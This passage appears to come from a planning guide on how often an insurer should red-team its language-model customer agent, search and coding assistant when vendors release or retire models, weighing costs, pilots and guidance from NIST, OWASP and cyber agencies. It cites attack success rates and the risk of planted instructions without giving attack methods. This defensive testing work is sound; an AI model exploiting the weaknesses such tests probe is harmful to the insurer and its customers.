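The insurer should switch the customer agent around 18 November, not on the 30th. Until Anthropic retires Sonnet 4.5, the insurer can go back to it if something goes wrong with the new version. If the campaign finds a serious problem, the team has a little over two weeks to fix it and test again. If it can't do both in time, the insurer should let the agent read records but not change them, have an employee approve each change, or turn the agent off. It shouldn't treat the retirement date as a reason to accept a failed test.

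The document search comes second. If the insurer did nothing, its users' questions would start going to a model that the insurer had never tested on 1 December, and the users would not notice. Google recommends moving to a Gemini 4 model, and Hydrogen becomes available on 12 November, just in time for the second campaign. The team should use a paid account for the tests. Google uses free-tier data to improve its products, so the insurer's private attack list could help train a model that the team later wants to test with it.

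The week of 23 November is for repeating tests after fixes. The email sorter can wait until 30 November because it only assigns each message to a department. An attacker who fools it can misdirect an email but can't read or change anything, so an adaptive test is enough.

A few users can have GPT-6.2 Astra before its full campaign. After a quick check on 18 November, the insurer could offer it to 20 of its 400 programmers, who would use it on copies of the code that contain no passwords and have no access to live systems. If damage is proportional to the number of users, a harmful change that would cost $400 a day across the whole company would cost $20 a day in the pilot. But one programmer with access to the live website could do as much harm as 400, so removing that access is more important than keeping the group small.

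A pilot with employees is also safer than one with customers. If 5% of customer accounts got the new version, an attacker who opened 50 accounts would have a 92% chance of getting it on at least one.

If the insurer spends $20,000 a month on GPT-6 Astra, switching the coding assistant to the new model would save about $4,000 a month. Waiting from 17 November to 11 December would therefore cost about $3,200, less than the price of one adaptive test. During the wait, the insurer also keeps a model whose weaknesses it already knows.

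The team does not test Carbon, Neon, Mythos 5.2 or Qwen4-Max. Testing Carbon before its introductory price ends on 30 November would save little in a $20,000 campaign, because 36,000 prompts would cost about $470 in November and $940 in December, when the price doubles.

Testing a model as soon as it comes out can also waste effort. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October and announced Carbon two weeks later. In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz complained that the announcement had largely invalidated his review of Argon's safety documents, although nobody could use Carbon yet.

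### Guidance from NIST, OWASP and the cyber agencies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not finished its security controls for this kind of system by late October 2026. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes plans for separate controls for language-model assistants, single agents and groups of agents. The only draft so far is an annotated outline, published in January, for predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast). NIST renamed the project in its October update because an executive order now requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

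Earlier NIST publications support repeated testing in general terms. NHI Management Group interprets NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as favouring treating risks continuously rather than checking once. NIST also warns, in a passage that Promptfoo quotes, that the quality of red-teaming depends on the team's background and expertise, which is a good reason not to replace a full campaign with a $550 automated check.

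The OWASP AI Exchange gives more practical advice. It recommends testing before deployment, after each fix and regularly in between, with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system. It also recommends running each test several times and sending attacks through the live system's filters. The schedule above follows this advice closely, but the AI Exchange doesn't specify how often to run the regular tests, so the interval formula sets that.

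When OWASP (2025) launched its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, it warned that no AI model is ever truly "done" or "secure". The guide recommends continuous monitoring for changes in the model and for attempts to plant instructions. Version 1.0 of the newer manual was open for public comment in July 2026, so its details may change.

National cyber agencies put more weight on limiting the damage. On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They advise organisations to work out what could go wrong and to keep checking their agents after deployment. They also suggest looking for alternatives to an agent, such as eliminating a low-value task. Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes advice to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly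 and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

The insurer's plan mostly fits that advice, since it keeps the old versions available and gives the pilot few permissions. However, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the agencies also recommend deploying agents gradually, starting with lower-risk tasks. Sonnet 4.5's retirement forces the insurer to move its riskiest system first. A company that wants to move lower-risk systems first has to begin well before the retirement date.

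Under ETSI's European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), organisations should treat major updates as significant system changes and reassess their security, according to Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*. A team that reads "major" as "a new generation" would not retest when moving from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, even though the attack success rate tripled between those versions in Franco's tests. A quick check of every update avoids having to guess which ones count as major.

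### The cost of testing this often

Twenty-four quick checks, eight adaptive tests and four full campaigns a year would cost the insurer about $133,000. A small company can't afford that, but it probably doesn't need that much testing. If its chatbot only answers questions about opening hours and a harmful change would cost $10 a day, the best interval between adaptive tests is about eight months.

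Reducing the possible damage often saves more than cutting tests. Suppose removing the customer agent's permission to change records lowers *L* from $400 to $25 a day. The best interval between tests then rises from 39 to 155 days, and the yearly cost of calendar tests and undetected damage falls from about $94,000 to $24,000. If employees can make those changes for less than the $70,000 a year this saves, the agent shouldn't have the permission.

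Companies can also skip releases. Fable 5.2 will stay available for at least a year. At the pace of early 2026, Anthropic would launch about 12 more flagships in that year. A company that changes models twice a year needs two full test campaigns per system instead of 12. It still has to run adaptive tests on the old snapshot, because attackers keep improving.

Automation reduces the cost of testing. Course notes by 0x4d31 cite a study in which automated attacks succeeded 69.4% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Only 5.2% of the red-teamers used automation, and they may also have been the most skilled, so automation may not explain the whole difference. Still, most of the cost in the three levels above is people's time, and automating the work that a program can do as well as a person frees experts to try the attacks that it can't.

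### When waiting is the greater risk

An old snapshot can be the less safe choice. For example, a company that stayed on Opus 4.8 out of caution would have kept that model's weakness to phishing and ransomware requests. In Franco's comparison of the three models, 26.7% of those attempts succeeded on Opus 4.8 and hardly any on the two Fable models.

If attackers are already exploiting a weakness in the current version, the team can compare the expected losses from upgrading immediately with those from waiting for the adaptive test. Suppose the weakness costs $400 a day and a quick check shows that the new version fixes it, but the team thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the new version has a different weakness that would cost $2,000 a day. Upgrading immediately would then cost an expected $500 a day until the test is finished, so waiting is slightly better.

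If the rest of the quick check also goes well and the team lowers its estimate to one in eight, the expected loss falls to $250 a day. The company should then upgrade the same day, give the system only the permissions it needs, and run the adaptive test on the live version that week. If nobody is exploiting a weakness in the old version, waiting a few days does little more than delay the lower prices and new features.
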